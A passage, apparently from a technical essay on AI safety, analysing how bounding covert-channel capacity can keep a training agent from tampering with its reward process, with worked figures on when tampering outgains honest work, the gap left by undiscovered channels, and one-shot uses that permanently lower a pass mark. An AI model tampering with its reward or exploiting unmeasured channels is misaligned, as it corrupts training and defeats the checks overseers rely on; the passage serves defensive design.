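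Small shifts also accumulate over training, which keeps reinforcing tampering as long as it earns slightly more reward on average and has no offsetting loss. Halving the advantage roughly doubles the number of updates needed, but training still produces the same policy. A bound on the channel can prevent this if the agent loses more reward by tampering than it can gain. For example, if using the channel leaves the agent with time to pass one fewer test, it loses 0.1. With a bound of 0.01 bit, tampering could still be worthwhile because it can gain up to 0.118, but with a bound of 0.005 bit it gains at most 0.083, so honest work earns more.

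All of these calculations require an estimate of the capacity, and the estimate leaves out any channel that nobody has found. A total that covered only files and network connections would omit the heat channel in the first example. Bounding influence therefore helps with channels that engineers know about but can't close, such as small timing differences, but they still have to look for others.

Capacity can also be the wrong measure of how dangerous a channel is. It usually means the rate a channel can sustain over many uses, and Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that this rate alone is not enough to judge the danger. They propose a separate criterion for small messages. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* similarly distinguishes systems that fail only under a sustained flow of information from those that a small, fixed amount can compromise.

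A reward process can easily be fragile in this sense. A channel that works once in a million episodes has an average rate close to zero, but if that one use lowers a pass mark and the change persists, it alters the reward in every later episode. To cover this case, the designer would have to treat the whole training run as a single use of the channel and bound the channel's capacity for that use.
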